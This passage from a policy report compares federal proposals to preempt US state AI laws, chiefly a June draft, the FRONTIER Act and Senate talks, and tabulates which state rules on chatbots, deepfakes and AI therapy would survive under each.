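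The boundary between development and deployment is unclear. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) quotes the draft's definition of development, which includes "determining training or fine-tuning objectives". A state that ordered OpenAI to train ChatGPT to refer overdoses to a poison centre would be regulating development. Fining OpenAI for each dangerous answer would be regulating deployment, but OpenAI would respond with the same training. Bullock notes that no existing preemption law uses the phrase "specifically regulating", so courts would have no precedent for interpreting it. He expects them to read it as covering more than the three frontier laws. For that reason he thinks the draft as written was worse than nothing, although he admires its federal safety rules.

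On 23 July, Obernolte introduced a narrower successor, *The FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). The bill would stop states from imposing new duties on developers for disclosure, outside audits and incident reports, but only where those duties relate to catastrophic risk. It defines a catastrophe as a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than a billion dollars of damage. The incident must also involve help with a weapon of mass destruction or a cyberweapon, a serious crime or cyberattack that the model commits without real human oversight, or a model escaping control. The woman's case is plainly outside this definition. Even if the same mistake injured 10,000 people, each injury would probably be a separate incident.

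The bill does contain a liability shield for auditors. Someone hurt in a catastrophe could sue the model's auditor only for wilful misconduct. Another clause would make the bill's own emergency procedure the only way for the federal government to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. If that clause had been law in June, Anthropic could have cited it against the export order on Fable and Mythos, though the Commerce Department would have answered that it was worried about foreign military users, not a catastrophe.

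### Which state laws would survive

The answer for content-specific laws depends on which federal proposal Congress might adopt.

| State rule | White House framework | June draft | FRONTIER Act as introduced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier safety laws | Displaced | Displaced for three years | Mostly displaced |
| New Jersey's ban on gun files | Survives | Survives | Survives |
| Illinois's limits on AI therapy | Probably survive | Survive | Survive |
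| New York's S7263, if it passes | Probably survives | Survives | Survives |
| Minnesota's nudification ban | Doubtful | Survives | Survives |
| Florida's proposed penalties | Probably displaced | Probably survive | Probably survive |
| Negligence and product claims | Mostly survive | Survive | Survive |

The first column is the least certain because the framework is a set of requests to Congress, not a bill. As Proskauer describes it, Congress would displace unduly burdensome state laws on AI uses that would be lawful without AI. S7263 fits that test surprisingly well, since liability under it depends on whether a human who gave the same answer would be breaking a licensing law. Minnesota's ban is harder to reconcile with the test, because a designer may lawfully use ordinary photo software to show a consenting woman in a bikini.

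The FRONTIER Act would expressly let states keep their consumer, criminal and privacy laws on the use of AI, as well as laws that protect children from sexual material, encouragement of self-harm and similar dangers. States could regulate the use of AI on the condition that they impose no obligations on developers concerning training, evaluation or release. The preemption clause covers only catastrophic risk, so a state could probably still require tests of a chatbot's medical answers before release, but a company would argue that the condition forbids this.

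The Senate has been working on a different bill. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), citing Reuters, reports that Republicans John Thune and Ted Cruz and Democrat Amy Klobuchar were discussing a duty of care for developers, limited to catastrophic risks. The bill would also let the government block the release of unsafe models and would override state AI laws. The negotiators had not published a text, so it was unclear how many state laws it would override. *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reports that the talks were stalled at the end of September.

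On 19 November Trahan's office published an outline of a revised FRONTIER Act that would change its federal standards from a maximum to a minimum, allowing more protective state laws to stand. Broadband Breakfast reported ten days later that the full text was still not public. The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January unless both chambers pass it first. Democrats will have a majority in the next House.

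Industry groups want one national rule to avoid the cost of following many state rules. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law. Its economist estimates that preempting state AI laws would improve the federal budget by about $600 billion through 2035, mostly through extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI. The estimate depends on the group's own assumptions about adoption and productivity. It is a weak argument for the bills under discussion in the House, since they would leave in place most state laws that affect what a chatbot may tell a user about medicines, therapy or sex.

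Proskauer sees more support from both parties in Congress for narrow measures on children and deepfakes than for broad preemption of state rules. In January 2026 the Senate passed a bill that would let victims of sexual deepfakes sue individuals who knowingly make or share them, according to Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026). The bill is aimed more at users than at the companies whose models generate the images.
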